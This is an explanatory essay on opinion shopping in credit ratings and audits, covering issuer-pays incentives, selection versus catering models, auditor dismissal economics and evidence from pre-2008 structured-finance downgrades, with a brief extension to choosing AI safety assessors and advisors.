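# Opinion shopping in credit ratings and audits, and in the choice of AI advisors

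## What opinion shopping is and who chooses the judge

Opinion shopping is the practice of seeking out a rater, auditor or advisor because they are likely to give the opinion one wants. The term comes from accounting, and American regulators have worried about the practice since the 1960s. It arises wherever the party being judged helps choose the judge. A company that sells bonds usually picks and pays the agency that rates them, and a company with public shareholders picks and pays its auditor. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) are in a similar position when they choose the outside firms that check the safety of their systems. So are the people who oversee AI when they can consult several AI advisors and keep the answer they like. Most of the evidence comes from ratings and audits, which have the longest record.

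By the definition of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a company shops for an opinion when it looks for an auditor who will back an accounting treatment that serves its reporting goals, even though the treatment "might frustrate reliable reporting". *Do Managers Successfully Shop for Compliant Auditors?*, a research summary from the European Corporate Governance Institute, quotes this definition and notes its breadth. A company may shop for a clean audit report, or for an auditor who will accept its treatment of a single doubtful item, such as the useful life of a machine or the size of a reserve against losses. The SEC's *Credit Ratings Disclosure* (2009), a proposed rule, describes ratings shopping as a bond seller's search for "the highest credit rating available from multiple credit rating agencies".

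### The honest second opinion

Rietberg (1988), in the law review note *Auditor Changes and Opinion Shopping*, gives two reasons why opinion shopping is unlike seeking a second medical opinion, a comparison accountants have sometimes used to defend it. A patient sees another doctor to learn what is wrong, whereas an opinion shopper has already settled on the answer and wants someone to lend it credibility. The patient also bears the consequences of the diagnosis. An audit opinion mainly serves creditors and investors, since the managers who sought it generally know the company's condition well.

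Purpose is the harder test to apply, because accounting standards leave room for judgment and a manager can believe in good faith that the auditor is wrong. ECGI notes that well-intentioned people also disagree over estimates, which gives a shopper a ready excuse for changing auditors after a dispute. Lennox (2002), in *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees*, quotes Espahbodi and Hendrickson, who distinguished managers who want to be right from those who have a fixed result in mind, and who noted that the accountant who agrees is rewarded with the audit. Outsiders rarely see the manager's motive or the reward. It is much easier to establish who will rely on the opinion, and if outsiders will, a search for a friendlier judge can hurt them whatever the manager believed.

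### Audit opinions

In an audit, an independent accountant examines a company's financial statements and gives an opinion on whether they fairly present the company's position under generally accepted accounting principles. Auditors can give four kinds of opinion. An unqualified or "clean" opinion means the statements are fair. A qualified opinion means they are fair except for some departure from those principles or some serious uncertainty. An adverse opinion means they are not fair, and a disclaimer means the auditor could not reach a view, generally for lack of information. US auditors must also warn when they have substantial doubt that the company will survive the coming year, and a report with this warning is called a going-concern opinion. Any report that is not clean or that carries a going-concern warning is an unfavorable opinion.

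Lennox cites studies that link unfavorable audit opinions to falling share prices and difficulty raising capital, and adds that they may lead to lower pay or dismissal for executives. Managers who own stock in the company also lose money. When Rietberg wrote, the SEC accepted only unqualified opinions as meeting the filing requirements of the securities laws. A company that disagreed with its auditor about an accounting treatment therefore had to give in, persuade the auditor or find another one.

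The audit committee, a group of the company's directors, formally has hiring and firing the auditor as one of its main responsibilities. Even a diligent committee is therefore part of the company being audited. In practice, managers have often made the choice. At US House hearings in 1985, a congressman asked the SEC's chairman how anyone could expect independence from auditors "hired, fired and paid by the corporate managers".

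Rietberg uses an invented manufacturer to illustrate opinion shopping. The manufacturer has a promising technology that will cost money for years before it earns any. To keep the spending off its own accounts, it plans to create a subsidiary and sell the stock to outsiders. It will lend the subsidiary the research money in return for notes that it can convert into stock at any time, and it will dominate the subsidiary's board. The present auditors object that this puts form over substance and insist that the two companies report as one. The manufacturer asks a second accounting firm, which is willing to approve separate accounts. The present auditors warn that they will issue a qualified opinion unless the accounts are combined, and the manufacturer replaces them with the second firm.

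Something close to this happened at Broadview Financial Corporation. In a 1985 case, the SEC alleged that Broadview had overstated its revenue and net income by about $4 million. Besides its original auditor, the company had gone to four of the eight largest accounting firms before it found an auditor that agreed with it. Broadview corrected its accounts without admitting or denying guilt.

Few companies leave such clear evidence of opinion shopping. A record 523 publicly traded companies changed auditors in 1984, up 75 percent from 1981. Of the companies that switched during those years, 19 percent had recently received some form of qualified opinion, but none gave that as the reason. About 70 percent of those that switched in 1984 mentioned lower fees and better service. Many were surely telling the truth, since accounting firms were then cutting their prices by 30 to 50 percent to win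 business. The number of switches therefore doesn't show how many companies wanted a more favorable opinion rather than a lower price.

### Credit ratings and who pays for them

A bond is a loan to its issuer that investors can trade. A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely the issuer is to repay. The best-known scale, Standard & Poor's (S&P), runs from AAA down through AA, A and BBB to lower grades, with pluses and minuses for finer steps. Each step is called a notch. Bonds rated BBB-minus or higher are "investment grade", and the rest are "speculative" or "junk".

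Investors want ratings because a borrower knows more about its own prospects than a lender does. White's *Credit Rating Agencies and the Financial Crisis* traces how regulators gave them another reason. In 1936 federal regulators barred banks from holding bonds that the published rating manuals classed as speculative. State regulators later tied the capital that insurance companies must hold to the ratings of the bonds they owned. In 1975 the SEC did the same for securities firms and recognized Moody's, S&P and Fitch as agencies whose ratings counted. A high rating thus lowered the interest an issuer had to pay and let the issuer sell to buyers whom the rules would otherwise have kept out.

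For six decades the investors paid. John Moody published his first ratings in 1909, mostly on railroad bonds, and he and his competitors sold them to bond buyers in thick manuals. In the early 1970s the major agencies switched to the issuer-pays arrangement, in which the seller of a security chooses and pays the agency that rates it. Nobody has established why. White lists four candidate explanations:

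- Cheap photocopying let investors pass the manuals around without paying for them.
- The bankruptcy of the Penn Central railroad in 1970 shocked the bond markets, and issuers became willing to pay for an agency's certification.
- The agencies realized, belatedly, that issuers needed ratings in order to sell to banks and insurers at all.
- Either side of an information market can pay, as with newspapers that live on readers or on advertisers, and which side does so may be an accident.

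White doubts the Penn Central story, since frightened investors should also have been willing to pay more for good information. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, mention only the photocopier, which made it easier for investors to share ratings. That explanation matters for reform because an agency that cannot stop this sharing may not be able to support itself on investors' fees. Cole and Cooley (2023), in *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies*, find in a model that payment by investors is efficient if the agency can overcome such free riding, and that otherwise the market produces too little information. The SEC reported that by 2009, agencies paid by issuers had produced 98 percent of the outstanding ratings from agencies it recognized.

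Before any public rating, the issuer, or the investment bank arranging the sale, can also describe the planned security to an agency and receive a preliminary rating, sometimes called a shadow rating. Skreta and Veldkamp describe this rating as private between the agency and the issuer unless the issuer pays to make it official. An issuer who dislikes the rating can alter the security or try another agency. The SEC interpreted "preliminary" broadly, to include a range of possible ratings or a spoken hint, and noted that a bank could ask about a type of deal before identifying the assets that would go into it. Investors see the rating the issuer decided to use, but unless someone tells them, they do not know whether the issuer received other ratings first.

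### Pools and tranches

The issuer-pays model ran for about thirty years without an evident breakdown. White attributes this to two features of the ordinary bond market. It had thousands of issuers, so an agency could risk offending any one of them, and the bonds were simple enough for outsiders to notice a bad rating. Structured finance, which pools loans or bonds and sells securities whose claims on the pool are ranked by order of repayment, had neither feature. A fairly small number of banks put these deals together, each could threaten to take a great deal of business elsewhere, and few outsiders could check the ratings. Rating these deals was also more profitable than rating ordinary bonds.

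Each layer of claims on a pool is a tranche. Holders of the senior tranche are paid first, so losses fall first on holders of the junior tranche. A collateralized debt obligation (CDO) is a tranched security backed by bonds, loans or other tranches. Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2008), in *The Economics of Structured Finance*, explain tranching with two bonds. Each bond pays $1, or nothing if it defaults, and has a 10 percent chance of default. The two bonds are pooled to back two claims of $1 each. The junior claim pays only if neither bond defaults, while the senior claim pays unless both do.

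If the two defaults are independent, the senior claim's risk is the chance that both happen, which is 0.10 × 0.10, or 1 percent. The junior claim's risk is the chance that at least one happens, which is 1 − 0.90 × 0.90, or 19 percent. The pool's expected loss is still 20 cents on $2, but half of the pool now has a tenth of the original risk and can earn a much higher rating.

The chance that both bonds default depends heavily on whether their defaults are independent. If each bond has a chance *p* of default, and the defaults have a correlation *c*, where 0 means independent and 1 means that the bonds always default together, then the chance that both default is *p*² + *c* × *p*(1 − *p*). When *p* is 10 percent, this gives the following risks.

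| Correlation between defaults | Senior claim's chance of default | Junior claim's chance of default |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 19% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 17.2% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 14.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

If one agency puts the correlation at 0.2 and another puts it at zero, their assessments of the senior claim will differ almost threefold, even though they agree completely about the underlying bonds. Both may be honest, because the correlation is hard to estimate. But an issuer with preliminary ratings from both has a reason to prefer the agency with the lower correlation estimate.

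Banks could also repeat the procedure by pooling the junior claims from two such pools, each with a 19 percent chance of default, and dividing them again. If all the defaults are independent, the new senior claim has a 3.6 percent chance of default, well below that of the original bonds, but any mistake about correlation now affects the calculation twice. Real pools held many more assets than two, and *The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2010) reports that issuers typically structured 70 to 85 percent of a deal as AAA. Moody's downgraded more than 36,000 tranches in 2007 and 2008.

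### Where choice enters

The party being judged can influence the outcome by choosing whom to ask, how often to ask, what to show and whom to dismiss. Bond issuers and audited companies can both make the first two choices. They can approach a judge with a reputation for leniency, and they can go to another after an unwelcome answer, as Broadview did.

An issuer can keep an unwelcome preliminary rating private, but a public company has to file its auditor's report. A company that expects a bad report must therefore act before the auditor signs it, mainly by dismissing the auditor. An issuer need only take its next deal to another agency.

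The American Accounting Association's *Opinion-shopping for auditors pays off for troubled firms* (2019) notes that a company can shop for an opinion by keeping its present auditor as well as by switching to a new one. Rietberg thought quiet pressure was a more pervasive problem than the open cases. An auditor who knows that another firm would sign may give way before anyone makes a threat, so a long and peaceful relationship between a company and its auditor is weak evidence that nobody shopped. Opinions can be too favorable through selection, where the client uses the most favorable of several honest opinions, or through catering, where the judge softens its standard to win or keep the client.

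A regulator or board member who has to rely on such opinions needs to detect opinion shopping and prevent it. Finding out whether someone shopped for an existing opinion requires estimating what the judges who were not chosen would have said. Preventing it means deciding in advance who picks the judge, how many judges the client may approach, which answers it must reveal, and on what terms it can dismiss a judge.

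## How choice inflates an opinion

White blamed the failure of structured-finance ratings largely on pressure from a few powerful banks. Skreta and Veldkamp showed that ratings can be too high even without pressure. In their model, agencies never adjust a rating to please a client, and the inflation comes only from clients choosing among ratings. Its size is easier to calculate than that of inflation caused by agencies catering to clients.

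### The best of several honest ratings

In the model, an issuer wants to sell a fixed quantity of a security, and investors do not know what it will pay. Two agencies can each estimate the payoff. Each estimate equals the true payoff plus a random error, and the errors are independent and average out to zero, so neither agency leans high or low. The sale then has three steps:

1. The issuer pays one agency for a preliminary rating, looks at it, and decides whether to pay the other agency for one too.
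2. The issuer publishes both ratings, one or neither, and pays a further fee for each rating it publishes.
3. Investors bid in an auction, and the price settles where they will buy the whole supply.

Investors dislike risk, so they pay less for an uncertain payoff. Publishing another rating makes them surer of the payoff, which raises the price, but a low rating also reduces the payoff they expect, which lowers the price.

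An example with invented numbers, based on the model's pricing formula, shows when the issuer hides a rating. Before any rating, investors expect a payoff of 100 with a standard deviation of 10, and the agencies' errors also have a standard deviation of 10. Suppose investors deduct a tenth of the variance (the standard deviation squared) to compensate for risk, so they pay 100 − 10 = 90 for the unrated security. One published rating halves the variance, which reduces the deduction to 5, and the expected payoff becomes the average of 100 and the rating. Two published ratings reduce the variance to a third of its original level and the deduction to 3.3, and the expected payoff becomes the average of 100 and the two ratings.

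If the ratings come back at 101 and 99, publishing both brings a price of 96.7 and publishing only the higher one brings 95.5, so the issuer publishes both. If they come back at 106 and 94, publishing both still brings 96.7, but publishing only the higher one brings 98, so the issuer hides the lower one. Ignoring publication fees, when the ratings are equally far above and below 100, the issuer hides the lower one whenever the gap between them exceeds about 6.7.

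Shopping inflates ratings in Skreta and Veldkamp's model because they assume that investors take a published rating at face value. They argue that this assumption is reasonable when a market is changing. Investors had a long record of ratings on simple bonds, where issuers had little to gain from shopping, but they did not have the long series of results on newer securities that they would have needed to notice the difference. Issuers sold under $10 billion of structured-finance CDOs in 2000 and nearly $200 billion in 2006.

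### How large the inflation is

Suppose an issuer gets two honest ratings and always shows the higher one. The higher rating equals the average of the two plus half the gap between them. The average of two honest ratings is right in the long run, so the shown rating is inflated on average by half the expected gap.

The difference between two independent normal errors is also normal, with a standard deviation of σ√2. A normal variable with mean zero and standard deviation *s* has an average absolute size of *s*√(2/π). The expected gap is therefore σ√2 × √(2/π), which is 2σ/√π, and half of it is σ/√π, or about 0.56σ. (Skreta and Veldkamp print this as σ/π, a slip that makes the inflation look little more than half its true size.)

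The table below gives the corresponding figures for larger numbers of ratings, computed by numerical integration. If σ is one notch, the second column is in notches.

| Honest ratings to choose from | Average inflation of the best one | In notches, if σ is half a notch | In notches, if σ is two notches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56σ | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 0.85σ | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 1.16σ | 0.6 | 2.3 |
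| 10 | 1.54σ | 0.8 | 3.1 |

A bond that deserves BB-plus sits one notch below investment grade. If its issuer could choose among five honest agencies with errors of about one notch, the best rating would on average reach investment grade. With ten agencies and errors of two notches, the best rating for a bond that deserves BBB-plus would average about A-plus.

The first few opinions add the most inflation. Going from one rating to two adds 0.56σ, while going from five to ten adds only 0.38σ. A rule that limited issuers to two agencies instead of ten would therefore leave more than a third of the inflation in place.

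These figures assume that the agencies err independently. If their errors have a correlation *c*, the inflation from selection is multiplied by √(1 − *c*), so a correlation of 0.5 lowers the figure for two ratings from 0.56σ to 0.40σ. An issuer can exploit only the part of the error on which the agencies differ. The shared part stays in every rating, and asking more agencies will not expose it. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) take the possibility of shared error seriously in *Did Asset Complexity Trigger Ratings Bias?*, a shorter account of the work. The agencies had no historical returns on the new securities and may all have underestimated how often mortgages would default together, so inflated ratings do not prove that anyone shopped.

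### Complexity and the number of raters

Skreta and Veldkamp define a complex asset as one whose ratings contain more noise (a larger σ). Agencies rate a simple bond almost identically, so the issuer has little to choose from. As σ grows, the ratings spread out and the highest one rises further above the truth. They use this to explain why the issuer-pays arrangement seemed harmless while most bonds were simple.

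Shopping for opinions works only when they vary enough to be worth comparing and buyers still believe them. Investors give less weight to a rating as its error grows, and eventually a good rating raises the asset's price by less than the rating costs. In the model's numerical example, the typical issuer seeks one preliminary rating for a simple asset, then two as complexity rises, then one again, and finally none. Inflation grows as complexity rises, then disappears when issuers stop seeking ratings.

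Issuers can also choose how complex to make a security. An issuer that must publish every rating it receives prefers the simpler of two designs, because noisier ratings only make investors more cautious. An issuer that can hide ratings may prefer the complex design because it is harder to judge, so its ratings vary more and the highest one tends to be higher.

Adding rating agencies increases the bias from selection, or at best leaves it unchanged if issuers ignore the newcomers. Each new agency gives issuers another rating to choose from, and competition may also lower the price of a preliminary rating, so that issuers sample more of them. Regulators usually want more firms when an industry of three gives poor service, and more competition could still improve ratings in other ways, such as by making agencies work harder.

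### Pass-or-fail opinions

Many opinions, unlike credit ratings, have only two possible outcomes. An auditor either gives a clean report or does not, and a safety assessor approves a system or refuses. An unsound applicant who can choose among judges needs only one of them to approve it by mistake. Suppose each judge wrongly approves an unsound applicant 10 percent of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all *n* judges refuse is 0.9ⁿ, so the chance of at least one approval is 1 − 0.9ⁿ.

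The last column below shows the reader's perspective, assuming that half of all applicants are sound, that judges also wrongly refuse sound applicants 10 percent of the time, and that every applicant keeps asking until a judge approves or no judges are left.

| Judges available | Chance that an unsound applicant gets an approval | Chance that an approved applicant is sound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% |
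| 2 | 19% | 84% |
| 5 | 41% | 71% |
| 10 | 65% | 61% |

With enough judges, nearly everyone gets approved, and the last column falls towards 50 percent, the share of sound applicants at the start, even though each judge is as accurate as before. More accurate judges help less than one might expect. If each wrongly approves an unsound applicant only 2 percent of the time, an unsound applicant who asks ten of them still has an 18 percent chance of approval. This chance rises more slowly with each added judge if the judges' mistakes are correlated. If judges with a 10 percent error rate all err on the same cases, as AI judges built in similar ways might, the chance stays at 10 percent however many the applicant asks.

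### When readers can undo the bias

A reader who knows how many opinions the issuer sought can correct for selection. If the issuer asked two agencies and showed the better rating, the reader subtracts 0.56σ. If a company had five chances at approval, the reader treats the approval as 71 percent reliable rather than 90. The reader still lacks the information in the hidden opinions, but their estimate is no longer too high on average.

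Knowing which agencies were asked can even eliminate the selection bias. Sangiorgi and Spatt (2015), in *Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias*, study an issuer whose ratings are either high or low and whose investors reason correctly. If investors can see that an agency has produced a rating, the issuer gains nothing by hiding it. Any issuer with a high rating would publish it, so investors treat an unpublished rating as low. This process, which economists call unraveling, makes the issuer disclose every rating even if no rule requires it.

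The reasoning fails when investors cannot see how many agencies an issuer asked. An issuer that shows one high rating may have asked one agency, or it may have asked two and hidden a low rating. Investors know that some issuers hide low ratings, so they pay less for every security with a single rating.

In one of Sangiorgi and Spatt's examples, a project costs $1 to fund and pays $2 if it is good and nothing if it is bad. Forty percent of projects are good, so the average project is worth 80 cents and nobody should fund one without a rating. Each rating is right 90 percent of the time. Bayes' rule, which updates the odds based on the evidence, gives the following results.

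| What investors see | Chance of failure | Value of the project |
|---|---|---|
| Two high ratings | 2% | $1.96 |
| One high rating, and they know the issuer asked only once | 14% | $1.71 |
| One high rating, and the search is hidden | 29% | $1.43 |
| One high and one low rating | 60% | $0.80 |

In the hidden case, an issuer with a high first rating asks a second agency for a rating 68 percent of the time. If the second rating is also high, the issuer sells the project for $1.96. If it is low, the issuer hides it and sells for $1.43 a project that is worth 80 cents and cost $1 to build. Investors do not lose on average, because they pay too little for projects whose issuers asked only one agency. But about 6 percent of all projects get funding that investors would have refused if they had seen both ratings. Sangiorgi and Spatt also describe the more familiar pattern, in which an issuer tries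 another agency only after a low rating. That pattern also persists when investors are rational.

Skreta and Veldkamp thought that once investors had learned to correct for shopping, full disclosure would be the only equilibrium and regulators would not need to act. Sangiorgi and Spatt agree only for markets where investors can see the contacts between issuers and rating agencies. Where these contacts are hidden, investors learn from experience to pay less, but they still cannot tell which issuers are hiding something. *Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?* (Kronlund, 2019) reports that bond buyers do pay less.

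The agencies won't necessarily disclose the search themselves, either. In Sangiorgi and Spatt's model, where each agency decides whether to announce its contacts with issuers, secrecy could persist, but openness could not under plausible costs. A rating is worth more to an issuer that can choose not to publish it, and the agency can charge for that option.

Some readers could not adjust for an inflated opinion even if they knew how inflated it was. If a capital rule treats every AAA bond alike, an insurer and its supervisor must use the rating to determine required capital, whatever they think of it.

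### Fees against reputation

The judges so far have been honest, but *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) allows an agency to lie when lying is profitable, which is called catering. The agency examines a security that is equally likely to be good or bad. Good securities never default and bad ones sometimes do. The agency sees an imperfect private signal and reports "good" or "bad", and the issuer pays the fee only if it chooses to publish the report. No issuer pays to publish a bad report, so an agency that honestly reports "bad" earns nothing.

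A false "good" earns the fee but puts the agency's reputation at risk. If the security defaults, investors discover the lie and ignore the agency's ratings from then on. After seeing a bad signal, the agency therefore inflates the rating if

fee > (chance that the signal is right) × (chance that a bad security defaults) × (value of the reputation).

Suppose the signal is right 80 percent of the time and a bad security defaults 25 percent of the time. A false rating is then exposed in 20 percent of cases, so an agency with a reputation worth $10 million will stay honest for any fee below $2 million. In a boom, perhaps only 5 percent of bad securities default. The chance of exposure falls to 4 percent, and any fee above $400,000 is enough to buy a false rating.

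The fee depends on which investors are buying. Bolton and colleagues divide investors into sophisticated ones, who understand the agency's incentives, and trusting ones, who take ratings at face value. Some investors are trusting because they have little reason to check, such as a pension fund manager whose pay hardly depends on returns. The more trusting investors there are, the more a good rating is worth to the issuer and the more the agency can charge for it. Bolton and colleagues expect more of them in booms, when inflated ratings are also less likely to be exposed, so agencies are more tempted to inflate. They also expect agencies to be softer on issuers that bring large or repeated business. A more accurate rating method has no clear effect on rating inflation, because it makes a false rating more valuable to trusting investors but also easier to expose.

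Most of this analysis assumes a value for the agency's reputation. In *Rating the raters*, Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009) derive that value from the agency's future business, which lets them test the agencies' defense that cheating would be too dangerous because their business depends on their reputation. They find that the defense holds only if a large enough share of the agency's income comes from something other than rating complex products. Once complex products are a major source of income, the agency is too lax at least some of the time, and it is certain to inflate ratings when its reputation is good enough. An agency can build trust with accurate ratings and then exploit it by inflating later ones, so a regulator who relaxes supervision of the agencies with the best records could be doing so just when they are most likely to inflate.

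Competition has a less certain effect on catering than on selection. In Bolton and colleagues' model, an agency with a rival can charge less for a false rating, but it probably also has less future business to lose. When both market structures produce honest reports, one agency is better than two, because a second gives the issuer another chance at a good report, which helps it sell to trusting investors at a high price. Two honest agencies are still better than one that inflates. Bolton and colleagues' model with a fixed reputation covers one period and their extension covers two, while Mathis and colleagues consider a single agency, so neither paper shows what happens when several agencies compete for decades.

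Complexity makes both selection and catering easier. Skreta and Veldkamp point out that when the rules for rating an asset are straightforward, an issuer has little to argue about. When the rating depends on judgment, an agency can defend several answers, so the issuer can press for the highest, and the agency can agree without reporting anything it knows to be false.

### What an auditor stands to lose

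An audit client usually stays for years, so most of the money at stake is in future fees. DeAngelo (1981) explained how this gives the client power over the auditor, and Simunic and Stein (1986) set out the reasoning in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*. The first audit is expensive because the auditor has to learn the business, and later audits cost less. Firms competing for a new client therefore bid less than the first year's work will cost them, a practice called low-balling. They expect to recover the loss from later fees that exceed their costs, but they can't if the client leaves early.

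The following figures are invented and ignore interest. An audit costs $500,000 to perform in the first year, and the winning firm bids $300,000. In each of the next four years the work costs $400,000 and the fee is $450,000, so the firm makes back its $200,000 loss by the end of the fifth year. At the end of the first year the client looks financially weak, and the auditor considers a going-concern opinion.

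- If the auditor gives the warning, the chance of dismissal goes up by 60 percentage points. The expected cost is 60 percent of $200,000, or $120,000.
- If the auditor keeps quiet, there is a 10 percent chance that the company fails and its creditors sue successfully for $1 million. The expected cost is $100,000.

Keeping quiet is cheaper by $20,000. But the other half of DeAngelo's argument is about the auditor's other clients. Suppose that each is worth $200,000 in future profits, and that exposure would also cost the firm a quarter of those profits. A small firm with two other clients could lose another $100,000, which raises the expected cost of silence only to $110,000, so it still keeps quiet. A large firm with a hundred other clients could lose another $5 million, which raises the expected cost of silence to $600,000, so it gives the warning. The other clients serve as a bond that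 the auditor forfeits if it is caught cheating, so DeAngelo expected larger firms to be more independent.

Simunic and Stein were not fully persuaded by the argument, which they called mechanistic. They noted that nobody had shown that auditors' costs fall much with experience of a client. The argument also treats the audit firm as one decision-maker, but a partner or local office may depend heavily on a client that hardly matters to the whole firm. *Does Size Matter?* (2000) examined individual offices for this reason. It found that among distressed companies, larger clients were more likely to receive going-concern opinions, which suggests that fear for the firm's reputation outweighed the fees.

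The 60-point added chance of dismissal in the example also needs explaining, because dismissing an auditor has drawbacks for the client. Teoh (1992) analyzed dismissal threats together with the stock market's reaction to auditor switches. A threat is credible only if the client would be better off carrying it out. The client needs another auditor who is likely to give a better opinion, and investors who will not infer from the switch that the first auditor's opinion was unfavorable. If investors react to a switch after a dispute as they would to the bad opinion itself, the client gains nothing from dismissal. In the example, anything that brings the added chance of dismissal below 50 points makes issuing the warning the better choice for the auditor, even for a firm with no other clients. Regulators can therefore strengthen an auditor's position without changing who pays, by making dismissals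 more conspicuous or more burdensome for the client.

### When the new judge is right

Some clients leave because the old auditor is wrong. Dye (1991) described a company with favorable information about its condition that its current auditor cannot see. An honest auditor will give such a company a worse opinion than it deserves. If another auditor can recognize the good news, perhaps because it knows the industry better, switching makes the opinion more accurate and investors gain.

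Chen, Francis and Hou (2017), in *Opinion Shopping through Same-Firm Audit Office Switches*, call this informationally motivated shopping and distinguish it from opportunism by managers. They studied US companies that switched offices within the same audit firm and concluded that most of the successful shopping was benign. The companies tended to have a low risk of bankruptcy, and they went to offices that issued few false alarms. Ha, in *The information content of auditor switches*, likewise argues that some switches are good news because they signal managers' confidence in the company's future.

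How much weight the benign account deserves depends on how many companies are sound. Suppose 500 of 1,000 companies are sound, and judges are wrong 10 percent of the time in either direction. The first judge refuses 50 sound companies and 450 unsound ones. All 500 try a second judge, who approves 45 sound companies and 45 unsound ones, so only half of the companies approved after a refusal are sound. If 900 of the 1,000 companies are sound, the first judge refuses 90 of each kind, and the second approves 81 sound companies and 9 unsound ones. In that case, 90 percent of the companies approved after a refusal had been wrongly refused.

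In both cases the two conflicting opinions cancel out, so a reader who sees both should think the company as likely to be sound as he did before seeing either. The calculation assumes that every company refused approval tries again and chooses its next judge blindly. Managers who know their company is sound may be more willing to pay for another opinion, which would favor the benign account. Managers who seek out a lenient judge have the opposite effect. A ban on second opinions would protect readers from some bad approvals, but it would hurt sound companies that the first judge wrongly refused. Requiring companies to disclose both opinions would let a sound company make its case.

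### Telling the accounts apart

A regulator who sees inflated opinions needs to know which of these causes is responsible, because a remedy for one may not fix another. Bolton and colleagues show that, in their model, making an issuer pay before it learns its rating removes the agency's financial motive to cater to it, but the issuer can still hide a bad rating. Forcing an issuer to reveal every rating does little good if the agencies have already inflated them all.

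In *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013) derive different predictions from shopping and catering for securities with two ratings. If issuers shop and agencies keep to their standards, securities with two top ratings should perform better than those with one, because an issuer with one top rating may have been unable to get a second. If agencies cater to issuers, the second rating adds no assurance of quality, and securities that have it should perform no better. An agency with strict assumptions would also be expected to move its rating towards that of a more lenient competitor. Griffin and colleagues acknowledge that the two explanations overlap, because agencies are under pressure to cater only if issuers can shop.

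Securities with one high rating can fail more often than those with two even when issuers hide nothing, because two good opinions are better evidence than one. A gap in failure rates is therefore not enough to prove selection. In Sangiorgi and Spatt's example, with no hidden ratings, a project with one high rating fails 14 percent of the time and a project with two fails 2 percent of the time. Hidden ratings raise the failure rate for projects with one high rating from 14 to 29 percent. To isolate this effect, a researcher has to estimate how a single rating would perform if the issuer had asked only once.

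For audits, the comparison is with what other auditors would probably have reported about the same company.

| Account | What it predicts for ratings | What it predicts for audits | Remedy it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection: honest opinions, best one used | Securities with a single rating do worse than the evidence in one honest rating would explain, most of all when they are complex | Companies keep or hire the auditor most likely to report favorably, though each auditor applies the same standard to all its clients | Reveal every opinion sought, or have someone else choose the judge |
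| Catering: the judge softens its standard | Ratings exceed the agency's own methods when a rival is more lenient or the issuer brings much business, and a second rating is no sign of quality | Auditors are softer on clients whose fees they can least afford to lose and who could easily dismiss them | Separate the fee from the result, make dismissal harder, and raise the cost of exposure |
| Benign change: the old judge missed good information | Securities with a better second opinion perform as well as that opinion implies | Companies that switch have few later failures and sounder accounts | Keep second opinions available, and show readers the first one too |
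| Shared error: all judges make the same honest mistake | Ratings are just as wrong when the issuer had no choice of agency | Auditors miss the same problems whoever appointed them | Improve data and methods, since changing who chooses will not help |

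## Testing for shopping in ratings: structured finance before 2008

Moody's downgraded 36,346 structured-finance tranches in 2007 and 2008, and nearly a third of them had been rated AAA. Benmelech and Dlugosz calculate that the average downgrade was 4.7 notches in 2007 and 5.6 in the first nine months of 2008, compared with 2.5 in 2005 and 2006. In 2002, when Moody's downgraded 30 percent of the corporate bonds it rated, the average cut was 1.8 notches. The contrast suggests that the original structured-finance ratings were too high.

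Shopping is one possible reason that ratings of structured securities were too high before 2008. Researchers could not see the preliminary ratings that issuers rejected, so they looked for signs of shopping in the published ratings. Their main test checks whether securities with one rating did worse than those with two, which would be expected if issuers chose the most favorable ratings but not if agencies loosened their standards to please issuers.

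### Tranches with a single rating

Benmelech and Dlugosz studied 30,499 tranches that served as collateral for 534 CDOs issued between 2005 and 2007. Most of the tranches were backed by mortgages or home equity loans. The data, from the investment firm Pershing Square, included each tranche's original ratings and its ratings in January 2008.

The raw downgrade rates do not suggest that issuers shopped for ratings. Agencies had downgraded 12.8 percent of the tranches with one rating, 16.2 percent of those with two and 21.8 percent of those with three. But most of the single-rated tranches dated from 2004 and 2005, before the worst mortgages were made, and issuers of complicated securities may have needed more ratings to sell them. Benmelech and Dlugosz therefore compared tranches of the same type and year, and found that those with one rating were 6.1 percentage points more likely to be downgraded.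 Among downgraded tranches, those with one rating fell 1.8 notches further than those with two.

The result is weaker for AAA tranches. Those with one rating were 13.8 percentage points more likely to be downgraded than those with three, but the gap between one rating and two was 7.7 points and not statistically significant.

S&P had supplied about 70 percent of the single ratings, and tranches rated only by S&P had the worst record. In one version of the analysis, which controlled for the number of ratings, having only an S&P rating added 17 percentage points to the chance of a downgrade, compared with 8 for Moody's and 9 for Fitch. Selection would produce this pattern if S&P's methods were the most lenient, since issuers who wanted only one rating would have gone to S&P. Among AAA tranches, however, it made no clear difference which agency had given the rating.

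An episode from 2005 gives more direct evidence that issuers knew which agency was lenient. S&P's model for CDOs backed by corporate debt assumed that companies in different industries default independently of one another. This assumption makes senior claims look much safer, as the two-bond example showed. Analysts at Wachovia Securities called it "outdated and implausible" and were not surprised that S&P dominated the publicly rated part of this market. On December 19, after updating its criteria, S&P put 35 tranches from 18 deals on watch for a possible downgrade. Fourteen of the deals had ratings only from S&P. Mark Adelson, who directed structured-finance research at Nomura Securities, thought the missing second ratings "probably reflected 'rating shopping'".

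Eighteen deals are a small sample, but the episode came well before the mortgage collapse, so the housing crash cannot explain it. The securities came under review because S&P had changed its criteria, and most of their issuers had used only S&P.

Benmelech and Dlugosz thought it unclear whether shopping had caused the wider collapse, since more than 80 percent of the tranches in their sample had two or three ratings. They added that a second rating does not rule out shopping. An issuer that can threaten to drop either agency may be able to get lenient treatment from both.

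### CDOs with two AAA ratings

Griffin and colleagues studied 2,790 CDOs issued from 1997 to 2007, with AAA tranches worth $1.8 trillion. Moody's and S&P both rated 84.7 percent of the AAA capital. Where both agencies rated a tranche and at least one gave it AAA, they agreed on AAA for 96.3 percent of the capital. If issuers hid bad ratings given by either agency, they did so in a small part of this market.

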